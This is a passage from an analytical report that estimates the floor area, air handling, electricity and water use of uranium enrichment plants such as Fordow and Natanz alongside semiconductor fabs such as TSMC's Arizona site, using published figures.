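In Cleanroom Technology's *The CHIPS Act hits milestones*, Davis Verheyen of Instant Cleanroom Solutions gives a much larger ratio, estimating that every square foot of cleanroom for wafer production needs roughly 50 more square feet of cleanroom to build or support it. At that ratio, Fab 18's 160,000 square metres would need another 8 million, more than eight times the plant's total floor area. The ratio therefore cannot describe a fab's own site, though Verheyen may have been counting the cleanrooms of all the suppliers who make the tools and materials.

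### The small fab

There is no real fab with 1,000 wafer starts a month to measure, so its area has to be estimated from larger ones. Scaling the Arizona cleanroom down in proportion to output gives 58,000 ÷ 20, or 2,900 square metres. Fab 18 gives a lower estimate of some 2,100 square metres, based on TSMC's expectation of more than a million wafers a year from the first three phases, or about 28,000 a month from each. AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* puts the Arizona fabs at around 25,000 wafers a month, between the 20,000 and 28,000 used in these two estimates.

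All these figures are too low, because the small fab needs at least as many machines as Rapidus's pilot line, which has about 200. If the 1,200 production machines of Intel's typical fab stood in a standard cleanroom of 29,000 square metres, each would take up about 24 square metres, including its share of the aisles. In a cleanroom the size of the one in Arizona, each would take up about 48 square metres. Two hundred machines would therefore need between 4,800 and 9,700 square metres.

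The estimates below use 7,000 square metres, near the middle of that range. This is about the area of a football pitch, and two to three times what proportional scaling would give. The least certain step is pairing Intel's tool count with TSMC's floor area, which could easily be wrong by half in either direction. A fab with spare machines for reliability would be near the top of the range.

Fab 18 has about 5.5 square metres of total floor for each square metre of cleanroom, based on 58,000 square metres of cleanroom per phase. At that ratio, the small fab would have about 38,000 square metres of floor, and at Fab 18's building density it would stand on about 1.7 hectares. Both figures are probably too low, because some support buildings do not shrink in proportion to output. A fab that makes a few hundred wafers a week still needs its own ultrapure water plant and safe storage for toxic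 gases.

### The volume of air

Floor area matters to a fab partly because the owner has to keep all the air above it clean. Two simple products describe the task:

cleanroom volume = cleanroom area × ceiling height

recirculated airflow = cleanroom area × air speed

In the cleanest rooms, air flows steadily downward in a uniform stream, and the faster it moves, the sooner it carries particles out. A higher ceiling adds volume but does not by itself add airflow, because the same stream travels farther.

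This calculation assumes a ceiling height of 5 metres, enough for tall machines and the overhead rails that carry wafers between them. MobileSyrup reported that the air in Intel's Fab 52 circulates six times a minute. At that rate, air travels the 5-metre height in ten seconds, or half a metre per second, which is barely noticeable as a draught.

| | Small fab | First Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom area | 7,000 m² | 58,000 m² |
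| Volume at 5 m height | 35,000 m³ | 290,000 m³ |
| Airflow at 0.5 m/s | 3,500 m³ per second | 29,000 m³ per second |
| Airflow at 0.25 m/s | 1,750 m³ per second | 14,500 m³ per second |

A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so at the higher speed the Arizona fab would move some 35 tonnes of air every second, and the small fab about 4 tonnes. The estimate includes a lower speed because half a metre per second is probably near the top of what a fab needs across its whole floor. Cleanroom Technology puts most semiconductor cleanrooms between international classes 4 and 6, with each higher class allowing ten times as many particles. Fab 52's class ten is the same as international class 4, the clean end of that range. Fabs also carry wafers between machines in sealed pods, so the air in the wider room can be dirtier than the air that touches the wafers.

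The volume in the table covers only the cleanroom. The same air also circulates through the fan deck and the subfab, so the whole loop holds perhaps three times as much. The fans that move this air use a noticeable share of a fab's electricity.

A centrifuge hall needs nothing like this. Its product never touches the air of the room, because uranium hexafluoride stays inside sealed machines and pipes from the moment it enters the plant until it leaves. Dust that settles on a centrifuge's casing does no harm to the uranium within. Ventilation has to carry off some heat and keep the air safe for staff, as it would in many workshops. (The building of the centrifuges themselves calls for cleaner conditions, but Iran planned to assemble Fordow's at Natanz.)

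If a hall the size of Fordow's had a 5-metre ceiling, it would hold about 16,000 cubic metres of air. Changing that air five times an hour, an ordinary rate for a workshop, would require about 23 cubic metres per second. The small fab has only about twice the floor area but would move 75 to 150 times as much air per second.

### Why a fab has the shape it has

An empty warehouse with 7,000 square metres of floor would make a poor fab, because the air loop and the machines' supporting equipment need space directly above and below the production floor. Vacuum pumps have to be close to the chambers they serve, since a pump draws less gas through a long pipe than a short one, and the obvious place for them is directly below. If each of Intel's four levels were 5 metres high, the building would be 20 metres tall, not counting the thickness of its floors and roof.

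Vibration imposes another constraint. A floor that trembles when someone walks past can spoil the alignment of one layer with the next. The simplest model of a floor is a beam resting on two supports, whose lowest natural frequency is

f = (π / 2L²) × √(EI / m),

where L is the distance between the supports, EI the beam's stiffness and m its mass per metre. A stiff floor has a high natural frequency and moves less when pumps, footsteps or traffic shake it. For a solid slab, the formula makes f proportional to its thickness divided by L². Doubling the thickness therefore doubles the frequency, while halving the distance between columns quadruples it. Designers do both. The result is a heavy slab on closely spaced columns, with the columns standing in the subfab among the pumps and pipes.

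The slab also has to support EUV machines, which weigh well over a hundred tonnes each. Installers need a strong route from the loading dock to each machine's place on the floor, and a crane above it. Cleanroom columns would get in the way of the machines and overhead rails, so designers prefer to space them far apart, which requires deep beams under the roof and adds to the building's height.

Stacking a second cleanroom on top of the first would save land, but the upper one would stand on a floor that shakes more easily and would need its own service levels. If the Arizona cleanroom is on a single level, that level alone covers 58,000 square metres, equal to a square 240 metres on a side.

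Centrifuge halls have far fewer requirements than cleanrooms. The machines need a firm, level floor, which solid rock or a slab on the ground provides, but no level of pumps beneath them. Iran's planners considered halls 10, 12 and 13 metres wide for much the same number of machines. To hold the small fab's cleanroom, a tunnel 13 metres wide would have to be about 540 metres long, more than twice the length of Fordow's hall, and several times as high as the cleanroom alone. Excavation on that scale is possible, but it would be a different kind of project from Fordow.

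### The areas compared

The small fab's cleanroom is about fourteen times the size of Habib's plant, or about six times if that plant's centrifuges were spaced as they are at Fordow. It is only about twice the size of Fordow's hall. Natanz has room for so many machines that its halls could be nearly as large as the cleanroom of the first Arizona fab. For production floor area alone, much of the difference that people usually attribute to the kind of plant comes from scale.

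The type of plant makes a bigger difference to size when the whole building is counted. The small fab has about 38,000 square metres of total floor area, more than four times the combined area of Fordow's hall and its largest surface building. Arizona starts twenty times as many wafers as the small fab but has only about eight times the cleanroom space.

In the table, "reported" means that the owner published the figure, "planned" means that it comes from a design drawing, and "estimated" means that someone inferred it from other plants. None of the production floor figures comes from an independent surveyor's measurement. The figures closest to measurements are the areas of land that TSMC has bought or laid out.

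| Plant | Production floor | Ratio to the 1,000-centrifuge plant | Total building floor | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-centrifuge plant | 500 m² (estimated by Habib) | 1 | Little more than the production floor (estimated) | No figure |
| Fordow | 3,250 m² (planned) | 6.5 | 8,750 m², hall and largest surface building only (part planned, part estimated) | No figure |
| Natanz, for scale | 25,000 to 55,000 m² (estimated) | 50 to 110 | No figure | No figure |
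| Small leading-edge fab | 7,000 m², range 5,000 to 10,000 (estimated) | 14 | 38,000 m² (estimated) | 1.7 hectares (estimated) |
| First TSMC Arizona fab | 58,000 m² (reported for Fab 18, estimated for Arizona) | 116 | 317,000 m² (estimated from Fab 18) | About 15 hectares for one fab (estimated), on a site of 457 hectares (reported) |

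## Estimating electricity demand

The small fab's cleanroom is only about twice the size of Fordow's hall, but the two plants differ much more in electricity use. A centrifuge plant needs power mainly to keep its rotors spinning, while a fab has to power its support levels as well as its production machines.

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate of electricity use, while a kilowatt-hour (kWh) measures energy, the total used over time. A plant that draws one megawatt all year uses 8.76 million kWh. Power figures can be averages or peaks. Utilities have to build for the peak, so the figure a utility quotes for a customer is usually higher than the customer's average over a year.

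### Spinning the centrifuges

Habib puts the power requirement of a P-2 centrifuge at 200 watts, about as much as a busy desktop computer. The 1,000-centrifuge plant would therefore need 200 kilowatts (0.2 MW), which a single fast charger for electric cars can deliver.

The 0.2 MW total is probably a little low for a whole plant, because it is the figure for one machine multiplied by 1,000 and leaves out the power for heating the uranium hexafluoride, ventilating the hall and lighting the offices. Habib took the 200 watts per machine from published literature and warned that better information might change it. Doubling the total to 0.4 MW would be a generous allowance for both problems.

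Scaling by the number of machines gives an estimate of 0.6 MW for Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges. This estimate is rougher because Fordow was to use IR-1s, an older generation for which Habib gives no power figure. If an IR-1 drew between 100 and 400 watts, the centrifuges would need between 0.3 and 1.2 MW.

The energy that a plant uses for each SWU is

energy per SWU = power × hours in a year ÷ SWU per year.

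A P-2 centrifuge that draws 0.2 kW and produces 5 separative work units (SWU) a year uses 0.2 kW × 8,760 hours ÷ 5, or about 350 kWh, per SWU. The 1,000-centrifuge plant would use about 1.75 million kWh a year to make roughly a bomb's worth of uranium. At ten US cents per kWh, the electricity would cost about $175,000.

### Ten times better, or fifty

Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, puts gaseous diffusion at about 2,400 kWh per SWU. At that rate, Habib's plant would need 1.4 MW instead of 0.2 MW. At commercial scale, enriching the fuel for Habib's one-gigawatt reactor by diffusion would take about 30 MW year-round, or 3% of the reactor's output, while P-2 centrifuges would take 4.4 MW.

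Sources disagree about how much more energy a diffusion plant uses than a centrifuge plant of equal capacity. Bernstein, then at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that it uses about 10 times as much. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a figure of 50 times. Habib's figures imply about 7 times.

The disagreement mostly disappears if the three estimates are for different generations of machine. Habib lists 5 SWU a year for the P-2, 10 for a Russian machine, 40 for a Urenco model and 300 for a very large American one. A bigger and faster machine presumably draws more power, but its output rises much more. The table shows how much a centrifuge drawing 200 watts would have to produce to match each estimate of energy per SWU.

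| Energy per SWU | Advantage over diffusion | Output needed from a 200-watt machine | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 kWh | None | 0.7 SWU a year | Bernstein's figure for diffusion |
| 350 kWh | 7 times | 5 SWU a year | Habib's P-2 |
| 240 kWh | 10 times | 7 SWU a year | Bernstein's ratio |
| 48 kWh | 50 times | 37 SWU a year | Boyer's ratio, applied to Bernstein's figure |

Boyer's 50 fits the Urenco machine closely, and Bernstein's 10 fits something between the P-2 and the Russian machine. Neither names a machine, so these matches are inferences. Bernstein was also writing about whole plants, and might have included ventilation and other services as well as the machines.

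The first row implies that Fordow's centrifuges could use more electricity per SWU than diffusion. At the 0.44 SWU a year that Barzashka and Oelrich calculated, 200-watt IR-1s would use about 4,000 kWh per SWU, and they would have to draw less than about 120 watts each to use less than diffusion. Boyer models Iran's machines at 1 SWU a year, but even at that rate a 200-watt machine would beat diffusion by a factor of only 1.4. The 50-fold advantage applies to modern commercial plants, but probably not to Iran's first machines.

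Fordow's electricity demand would not have made it conspicuous. Its energy use per SWU may have been terrible, but the plant did so few SWU that its total load stayed around a megawatt at most. Weak centrifuges lengthen the time needed for enrichment more than they increase electricity use, so the number of machines is a better guide to a small plant's load than the energy per SWU.

If Fordow had been refitted with better machines that matched the P-2 in both power and output, its load would still have been about 0.6 MW, even as its capacity rose.

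### What utilities expect a fab to draw

Arizona Public Service (APS), the utility that supplies TSMC's Arizona site, estimates that the first phase needs about 200 MW, according to the Arizona Technology Council's *Utility company makes progress*. In its environmental assessment, NIST estimates a lower demand of 2.85 million kWh a day for each of the first three fabs at full production, an average of 119 MW.

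Both figures could be right. APS has to be able to meet the fab's highest possible demand on the hottest afternoon of a Phoenix summer, with some margin for later changes, while NIST's figure is for a typical day. An average of about 60% of the planned maximum is ordinary for a large industrial customer, though a fab might be expected to use a higher share because it runs day and night.

The lower number also warrants caution. NIST based its estimates on observations of Fab 18 in Taiwan. It gave all three fabs the same electricity demand, although the second and third will use finer processes and its water estimates rise from each fab to the next. The electricity figure therefore looks more like a site average than a calculation for the first fab.

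Intel's Ocotillo campus, in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, is a second case. Salt River Project (SRP), the area's other large utility, put the campus's load at roughly 230 MW and expected two new fabs to add 400 MW, or 200 MW each. CHIPS for America, the US government's subsidy programme, describes both as leading-edge logic fabs.

Wen-sheng Tseng, the head of Taiwan's state power company, Taipower, gave the same figure of around 200 MW per wafer fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan expects power demand to increase by more than 5GW by 2030*.

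The matching 200 MW figures from APS, SRP and Taipower are weaker evidence than they appear, because all three are round planning numbers, not meter readings. The fabs also differ in size, since TSMC's Arizona cleanrooms are about twice the standard size. The identical figures therefore suggest that people in the industry use 200 MW as a rule of thumb.

Demand forecasts for the whole Arizona site have risen as TSMC's plans have grown. *The Success of US Chip Manufacturing Hinges on Our Electric Grid* (Heins) cites an APS figure of 1,200 MW from when TSMC planned up to six fabs, which again works out to 200 MW per fab. In 2026, APS asked the state regulator to approve a contract with an estimated demand of about 1,900 MW at full buildout, according to KJZZ's *Document shows TSMC could use as much energy as 300,000 homes* (2026).

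By then TSMC had announced much more. The Business Times' *TSMC expects ‘strong, multi-year’ demand for AI chips* lists 12 fabrication and packaging plants and a research centre across current and planned projects. If the contract covers all 12 plants, they average about 160 MW each. Packaging plants probably need less than fabs, so the average for the fabs would be somewhat higher.

The estimates here use 119 MW as the average load of the first Arizona fab and 200 MW as the most it is likely to draw. NIST expects the fab to also burn 14,160 therms of natural gas a day, equivalent to a steady 17 MW of heat.

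### Where the electricity goes

NIST gives only the total. Greg Jackson, TSMC Arizona's director of facilities, told AZ Big Media that the production line uses most of the electricity, but he gave no figures. The split below is therefore an estimate from typical engineering values, and any single item could easily be off by a third.

The Arizona fab's EUV machines would take 4 to 9 MW, less than a tenth of the total, despite the reputation of lithography, the industry's name for patterning, for using enormous amounts of power. Each machine draws roughly a megawatt, more than all of Fordow's centrifuges on the central estimate, but the fab has few of them. At 20 passes per wafer, it makes 4.8 million exposures a year, which implies between four and nine machines at the two rates of work mentioned earlier.

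TSMC reduced the peak power draw of its EUV machines by 44%, according to 3DTested's *TSMC reduces peak power consumption of EUV tools by 44 percent*. The company expects this to save 190 million kWh by 2030, less than 1% of the electricity it used in 2024 alone.

For the cleanroom air, the calculation starts from the airflow estimated earlier, 14,500 to 29,000 cubic metres per second:

fan power = airflow × pressure rise ÷ fan efficiency.

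A pressure rise of 200 pascals (about 0.2% of atmospheric pressure) and an efficiency of 50% are reasonable guesses, and they give 6 to 12 MW.

Almost all the electricity a fab uses turns into heat, which the fab has to remove. A cooling system typically moves about five units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. At that ratio, cooling would take a sixth of the total, or about 20 MW. Jackson said that most of the waste heat leaves through cooling towers, but that TSMC diverts some of it back into the process so that it does not have to run boilers.

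Making water ultrapure takes roughly 10 kWh per cubic metre, mainly to pump it through fine membranes. The first fab takes in about 18,000 cubic metres of city water a day, according to NIST, so purifying it would take about 8 MW. Recycling used water adds to that, though the fab doesn't purify all its water to the same standard.

The electricity used to produce gases is the hardest to attribute. Fabs use huge volumes of nitrogen to flush air and moisture out of machines. If a large fab uses 50,000 cubic metres an hour, and separating each cubic metre from air takes 0.25 kWh, production draws about 12 MW. The two gas companies at the Arizona site may have their own meters, so NIST's figure for the fab could exclude this electricity.

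| Use of electricity | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 6 MW | 4–9 MW |
| Other production machines and their pumps | 64 MW | 47–84 MW (the remainder) |
| Cleanroom fans | 9 MW | 6–12 MW |
| Cooling | 20 MW | 15–24 MW |
| Water treatment | 8 MW | 4–12 MW |
| Nitrogen and other gases | 12 MW | 6–15 MW |
| Total | 119 MW | |

Production machines draw about 70 MW, or 59% of the total, which fits Jackson's description. If the fab has 1,200 production machines, like Intel's typical fab, each draws an average of 58 kW, including its share of the pumps below. That is about as much as 290 of Habib's centrifuges.

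### Energy per wafer

A second way to estimate a fab's load is to multiply the energy used per wafer by the number of wafers. TSMC used 25.55 billion kWh in 2024, according to 3DTested. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025) puts the company's capacity that year at more than 16 million wafers, counted as if all were 300 millimetres across. Dividing the electricity use by the capacity gives about 1,600 kWh per wafer.

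This is too low for an advanced wafer, for two reasons. TSMC did not necessarily fill all its capacity, and at 80% the average would be 2,000 kWh. More importantly, the average includes older processes that need far fewer steps. For the Arizona fab, 1,600 kWh is best treated as a floor:

20,000 wafers a month × 12 × 1,600 kWh ≈ 380 million kWh a year, or 44 MW.

A leading-edge wafer might reasonably need two or three times the company average, which would put the fab between 88 and 131 MW. NIST's 119 MW is within that range and implies about 4,300 kWh per wafer, or 3,100 if the fab starts 28,000 wafers a month, as TSMC expected from each phase of Fab 18. An average of 200 MW would imply 7,300 kWh per wafer, more than four times the company average. That seems high, which supports treating the utilities' figure as a maximum.

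The check is only partly independent. None of these sources gives a measured figure for the energy used to make a single advanced wafer, and "two or three times" is a judgement. But only a large error would put the fab's demand outside the range of roughly 90 to 200 MW.

The energy used per wafer also changes as a process matures. TSMC aims to double the energy efficiency of each process within five years of starting volume production. TCAN, a Taiwanese climate group, found that the 5-nanometre process had improved by only 60% by its fifth year, so the same work took about 63% as much energy as at the start. The 3-nanometre process had improved by 50% in its second year. Some of the gain may come from filling the fabs, since fans and idle machines use electricity even when the fabs are processing few wafers. A state with no experience of a process would start with low efficiency and might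 not improve.

### The small fab

Dividing the Arizona fab's load by 20 gives about 6 MW for the small fab. That is too low because the small fab needs at least 200 production machines, a sixth of the number assumed for Arizona. Proportional scaling made the cleanroom estimate too small for the same reason.

An idle production machine still uses a lot of power because its vacuum pumps keep running and its heated chambers stay hot. Letting the chambers cool and reheating them would take hours and might spoil the next wafers. The estimate below assumes that 60% of a machine's normal draw continues regardless of how many wafers it handles, and that half the electricity for water and gases depends on the number of machines and half on the number of wafers.

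| Part of the small fab's load | Fixed | Scales with output |
|---|---|---|
| Production machines and pumps | 7.0 MW | 1.4 MW |
| Cleanroom fans | 1.1 MW | — |
| Water and gases | 1.7 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Cooling | 2.0 MW | 0.4 MW |
| Total | 11.8 MW | 2.3 MW |

The small fab would draw about 14 MW in total, and more than four-fifths of that is fixed. It would use about 10,000 kWh per wafer, more than twice as much as the Arizona fab. Its annual use would be about 123 million kWh, which would cost around $12 million at ten cents per kWh. That is small compared with the price of the EUV machine and 200 other machines.

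A simpler method gives nearly the same answer. The Arizona fab draws about 2 kilowatts per square metre of cleanroom, so 7,000 square metres would need 14 MW. The agreement is not strong evidence, because the estimates of floor area and power both assume the same number of machines. The area could be anywhere from 5,000 to 10,000 square metres, which gives a range of 10 to 20 MW.

The estimate depends less on the assumption about idle machines than on the starting figure for Arizona. If idle machines drew 40% of their normal power, the total would be 12 MW, and at 80% it would be 16 MW. If the Arizona fab averaged 200 MW, the small fab would need about 24 MW. An owner who switched most machines off between batches might approach the proportional 6 MW, but would have to accept more spoiled wafers and much more waiting.

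The small fab's large fixed load also makes its electricity use a poor guide to its output. Doubling output to 2,000 wafers a month would raise consumption by only about a sixth, and the fab would still draw nearly 12 MW if it sat idle but ready to start.

### The four plants beside familiar loads

News reports usually convert large loads into numbers of homes, but the power assumed per home can differ by a factor of five. APS's estimate of 300,000 homes for TSMC's 1,900 MW implies 6.3 kilowatts per home. KJZZ's *Arizona utilities scramble to keep up* (2026) equates a proposed data centre's 3,000 MW with 2.4 million homes, or 1.25 kilowatts each. The figures probably differ because APS uses a home's peak demand, on a summer evening with the air conditioning on, while the other figure is an average over the year. At 1.25 kilowatts per home, TSMC's full site would use as much power as 1.5 million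 homes.

The table uses 1.25 kilowatts because the central estimates for the four plants are averages. It also compares each plant with APS's record demand of 9,164 MW on 2 August 2026, reported in ABC15's *Who pays as U.S. data center boom puts pressure* (2026).

| Plant | Central estimate | Low to high | Average homes | Share of APS's record demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-centrifuge plant | 0.2 MW | 0.1–0.4 MW | 160 | 0.002% |
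| Fordow | 0.6 MW | 0.3–1.2 MW | 480 | 0.007% |
| Small leading-edge fab | 14 MW | 6–24 MW | 11,000 | 0.15% |
| First TSMC Arizona fab | 119 MW | 88–200 MW | 95,000 | 1.3% |

On the central estimates, the small fab draws about 70 times as much power as the 1,000-centrifuge plant and 23 times as much as Fordow. Even the lowest estimate for the fab is five times the highest for Fordow. The energy that Habib's plant needs to make a bomb's worth of uranium would run the small fab for about five days, or the Arizona fab for 15 hours.

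Arizona's fab is large even for a big utility. Until recently, APS's biggest customer had been a mine that needed 75 MW, according to AZ Big Media's *Why APS COO Jacob Tetlow says grid growth is needed*. The small fab would need 14 MW, about a fifth as much, so a utility of APS's size could supply it without doing anything unusual. Supplying it would be much harder in a country with a small grid or in a remote district with a single weak line.

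The solar panels over the 4,000-space car park at TSMC's Arizona site can produce 14.5 MW in full sun. A desert array averages perhaps a quarter of its maximum over a year, which here is about 3.6 MW. That is 3% of what the first fab uses and six times the estimate for Fordow.

The size of the enrichment plant has little effect on this comparison. Natanz would need about 10 MW if all 50,000 planned centrifuges were installed and each drew Habib's figure of 200 watts. Even with halls several times larger than the small fab's cleanroom, it would use less electricity than the fab.

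## Estimating water use and waste

A fab needs water for its cooling towers as well as for rinsing wafers. Published water figures for the same fab can differ by a factor of five, because writers use "water use" for three different quantities:

- Total use is all the water the fab's systems need in a day. It counts a litre again each time the fab reuses it.
- Fresh intake is the water that arrives from outside, usually from the city.
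- Loss is the water that evaporates, so that no sewer or treatment plant ever gets it back.

Two balances connect them:

total use = fresh intake + recycled water

fresh intake = evaporation + discharge

The balance for fresh intake holds over any long period, because water that enters the site has to leave as vapour or through a drain. (A little also leaves in sludge and chemical waste.)

### From the city main to the sewer

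City water goes first to the fab's ultrapure water plant. Ordinary water tests measure trace elements in parts per million, but TSMC's Arizona fab reduces them to parts per billion or less, according to Jackson, the facilities director, in AZ Big Media's *Here’s how TSMC Arizona is committing to environmental stewardship*. The plant's membranes discharge the contaminants in a stream of reject water. Hard water makes this stream larger, and Phoenix's supply has more magnesium and calcium than Taiwan's, according to AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona begins construction on new industrial water plant* (2025).

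The ultrapure water then goes to the machines that rinse wafers. The first rinse after a cleaning step carries away most of the acid, and water from the last rinse may be cleaner than tap water. Fabs use separate drains for different kinds of wastewater so that the dirtiest streams don't contaminate the ones that are easy to reuse.

In Arizona, an on-site treatment centre cleans industrial wastewater well enough for scrubbers, which wash pollutants out of exhaust air, and for cooling towers, but not for wafers. A cooling tower trickles warm water through moving air, and the part that evaporates cools the rest. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water, called blowdown, and replace it. As of March 2026, the site was sending its treated wastewater back to Phoenix's municipal system, according to AZ Big Media's *Managing Arizona’s most precious resource*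 (2026).

### What the first Arizona fab takes from the city

TSMC said in August 2025 that its first Arizona fab uses about 4.75 million gallons a day and that 65% of this is recycled water, according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities*. The fresh intake would then be

4.75 million × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 million gallons a day, or 6,300 cubic metres.

The true intake could be higher. Hupka (2025), in *TSMC Building Water Reclamation Plant to Reduce Draw On Municipal Supply*, reports that TSMC's recycling rates leave out evaporation, which the company puts at 15% to 20% of daily use. If the 65% applies only to the water that remains, and evaporation takes 17.5%, the intake is

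4.75 million × (1 − 0.65 × 0.825) ≈ 2.2 million gallons a day, or 8,300 cubic metres.

The figure of 4.75 million gallons a day is probably a design value, not a meter reading. It equals the 18,000 cubic metres a day that NIST projected in 2024 for the fab at full production, and the fab was still increasing production in 2025.

It nevertheless passes two rough checks. Evaporating a cubic metre of water takes about 680 kWh of heat, so one megawatt of heat can evaporate about 35 cubic metres a day. The fab's 119 MW would evaporate about 4,200 cubic metres a day, or 1.1 million gallons, if all the heat left that way. TSMC's 15% to 20% is 0.7 to 1.0 million gallons, which is reasonable because warm exhaust air also carries off some heat.

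The other check is based on wafer output. Real Estate Daily News cites an industry figure of 2,200 to 3,000 gallons of ultrapure water for each 300-millimetre wafer. At 20,000 wafers a month, rinsing would take 1.5 to 2.0 million gallons a day. That is close to the estimated intake, as expected if the city supplies the rinse water and recycled water goes only to cooling towers and scrubbers. The match is partly luck, because the industry figure is not specific to leading-edge wafers, which go through more rinses than most.

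The estimate of electricity use assumed that the fab purifies all 18,000 cubic metres. Purifying only the fresh intake would take about 3 MW instead of 8 MW, though treating wastewater for reuse also takes some power. The difference hardly changes the fab's total load.

### Why the published estimates differ

An earlier estimate for the Arizona plant was 8.9 million gallons a day, nearly twice TSMC's figure. That is almost exactly 10,000 acre-feet a year. Water managers in the western United States prefer to measure in acre-feet (325,851 gallons each), so the round number looks like a planning allowance.

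The figure of 10,000 acre-feet a year per fab may come from the projection for the whole site. Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *Silicon Desert* (2022) puts demand at 35,000 to 40,000 acre-feet a year at full buildout and describes the site as having room for perhaps four fabs, which would be 10,000 each at the upper end. The article gets some numbers wrong (it gives TSMC's site as 12,000 acres, about ten times its real size), but the Taipei Times also reports 40,000 acre-feet and attributes it to Phoenix officials, who assumed six fabs.

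The projection works out to 5.2 to 6.0 million gallons a day for each of six fabs. That is close to the average of about 5.5 million for TSMC's first three Arizona fabs, based on Axios's combined figure of 16.4 million. The site projection therefore appears to be total use, with no allowance for recycling.

Axios also reports that the city will have to supply only about 4.2 million of the 16.4 million gallons. This is a useful clue to what TSMC means by its recycling rates. If the company recycled 90% of all the water it used, the three fabs would need only 1.6 million gallons from the city. If it recycled 90% of what is left after 17.5% has evaporated, they would need

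16.4 million × (1 − 0.9 × 0.825) ≈ 4.2 million gallons.

The agreement could be a coincidence, but it fits Hupka's account that the rates leave out evaporation.

| Published figure | Million gallons a day | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first fab | 4.75 | Total use |
| The same, after 65% recycling | 1.7–2.2 | Fresh intake |
| Earlier estimate | 8.9 | One fab, from a generous planning allowance |
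| First three fabs | 16.4 | Total use |
| First three fabs, city supply | 4.2 | Fresh intake after about 90% recycling |
| Full site, 35,000–40,000 acre-feet a year | 31–36 | Total use of six fabs |

The estimates of 1.7 million and 36 million are consistent once they are adjusted to cover the same number of fabs and the same kind of water.

### Recycling 85% to 90%

TSMC began building a larger reclamation plant at the Arizona site in August 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. It will turn industrial wastewater back into ultrapure water, whereas the current treatment centre makes water only for support systems. TSMC plans to recycle 85% at first and 90% or more later. The table gives the first fab's intake at each rate, in millions of gallons a day.

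| Recycling rate | Intake if the rate covers all water used | Intake if the rate leaves out evaporation |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (now) | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 85% (planned for 2028) | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% (later goal) | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The middle column cannot be right at 90%, because the fab loses at least 0.7 million gallons a day to evaporation and has to bring in at least that much to replace it. The more realistic estimate is that the new plant will nearly halve the intake, from 2.2 million to 1.2 million gallons a day (about 4,600 cubic metres).

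Josh Lepawsky, an expert on electronics waste interviewed in *Water-guzzling chipmaker TSMC and drought-plagued Arizona are an unlikely pair* (Sloan, 2024), made a similar objection. He said that a fab that recycles 90% of its water still needs a complete new supply every ten days. With evaporation included, that would be about every four days. He also objected that TSMC had promised "near zero" wastewater discharge in Arizona without giving a number. On the figures above, the first fab would still discharge about 0.4 million gallons a day at 90% recycling, compared with 1.4 million at 65%.

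In 2020, Intel's campus in Chandler received 12,566 acre-feet of fresh water and 3,242 of reclaimed water from the city and discharged 12,971, according to the Reynolds Center. The difference is 2,837 acre-feet, although Intel's spokeswoman put the loss to evaporation and irrigation at 1,621. On either figure, the campus returned more than four-fifths of what it took in, and Chandler reuses that water. TSMC's first fab, at 90% recycling, would take in much less for its size but evaporate about two-thirds of that intake. Intake therefore indicates how much pipe and treatment capacity a fab needs from its city, but it is a poor measure of how much water is lost.

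Recycling at these rates requires a separate treatment plant on the site. TSMC's will cover 15 acres (6 hectares) and serve the first two fabs, with room to expand for more. That is about 3 hectares per fab, a fifth of the 15 hectares that a large fab seems to need. Intel's treatment plant in Chandler covers 12 acres (5 hectares). Such plants typically have holding tanks for each kind of wastewater, bacteria that break down organic matter, several stages of membrane filtration, and evaporators that boil down the remaining salty liquid.

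If Phoenix's water carries about 0.6 kilograms of dissolved minerals per cubic metre, an intake of 4,600 cubic metres a day brings in roughly 1,000 tonnes of minerals a year. A fab that discharges no wastewater would have to truck all of these minerals away as a solid or a thick brine.

### The small fab's water

The small fab's water use, like its electricity use, doesn't shrink in proportion to its output. Rinse water depends mostly on the number of wafers. Water for cooling and scrubbing depends more on the machines and the heat they give off. The small fab's load is 14 MW, about 12% of the Arizona fab's.

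The estimate below assigns 6,600 of Arizona's 18,000 cubic metres a day to rinsing, the midpoint of the industry range, and scales the rest with electricity:

6,600 ÷ 20 + 11,400 × 0.12 ≈ 1,700 cubic metres a day.

Scaling everything by wafers would give 900 cubic metres, and scaling everything by electricity would give 2,100. The intake would be the full 1,700 cubic metres (0.45 million gallons) without any recycling, and around 800 with recycling like Arizona's today.

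The Phoenix estimate of 40,000 acre-feet for 160,000 homes works out to about 0.84 cubic metres a day per home. At that rate, the small fab would take in as much water as 950 to 2,000 homes, and the first Arizona fab as much as 7,500 to 9,900 homes.

### Water at an enrichment plant

The National Enrichment Facility near Eunice, New Mexico, is a good reference for centrifuge plants because its owner, then Louisiana Energy Services and now trading as Urenco USA, had to publish estimates to get a licence. The plant is far larger than either enrichment plant in this comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Environmental Impact Statement for the Proposed National Enrichment Facility in Lea County* (2005) describes a plant of 3 million SWU a year, 600 times the capacity of Habib's. In World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity*, Urenco says a further 2.1 million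 SWU would be an increase of nearly 50%, which implies that capacity has since grown to more than 4 million.

For the 3-million-SWU plant, the NRC expected an average water demand of 240 cubic metres a day (63,423 gallons). Its peak figure of 2,040 cubic metres a day is 24 times the hourly peak of 85 cubic metres in Louisiana Energy Services' *Environmental Report*, and the plant was unlikely to draw that much for a whole day. Urenco USA later lowered its estimate of annual use from 23.1 million gallons to 15.8 million, or about 160 cubic metres a day, according to its 2012 application to expand the site.

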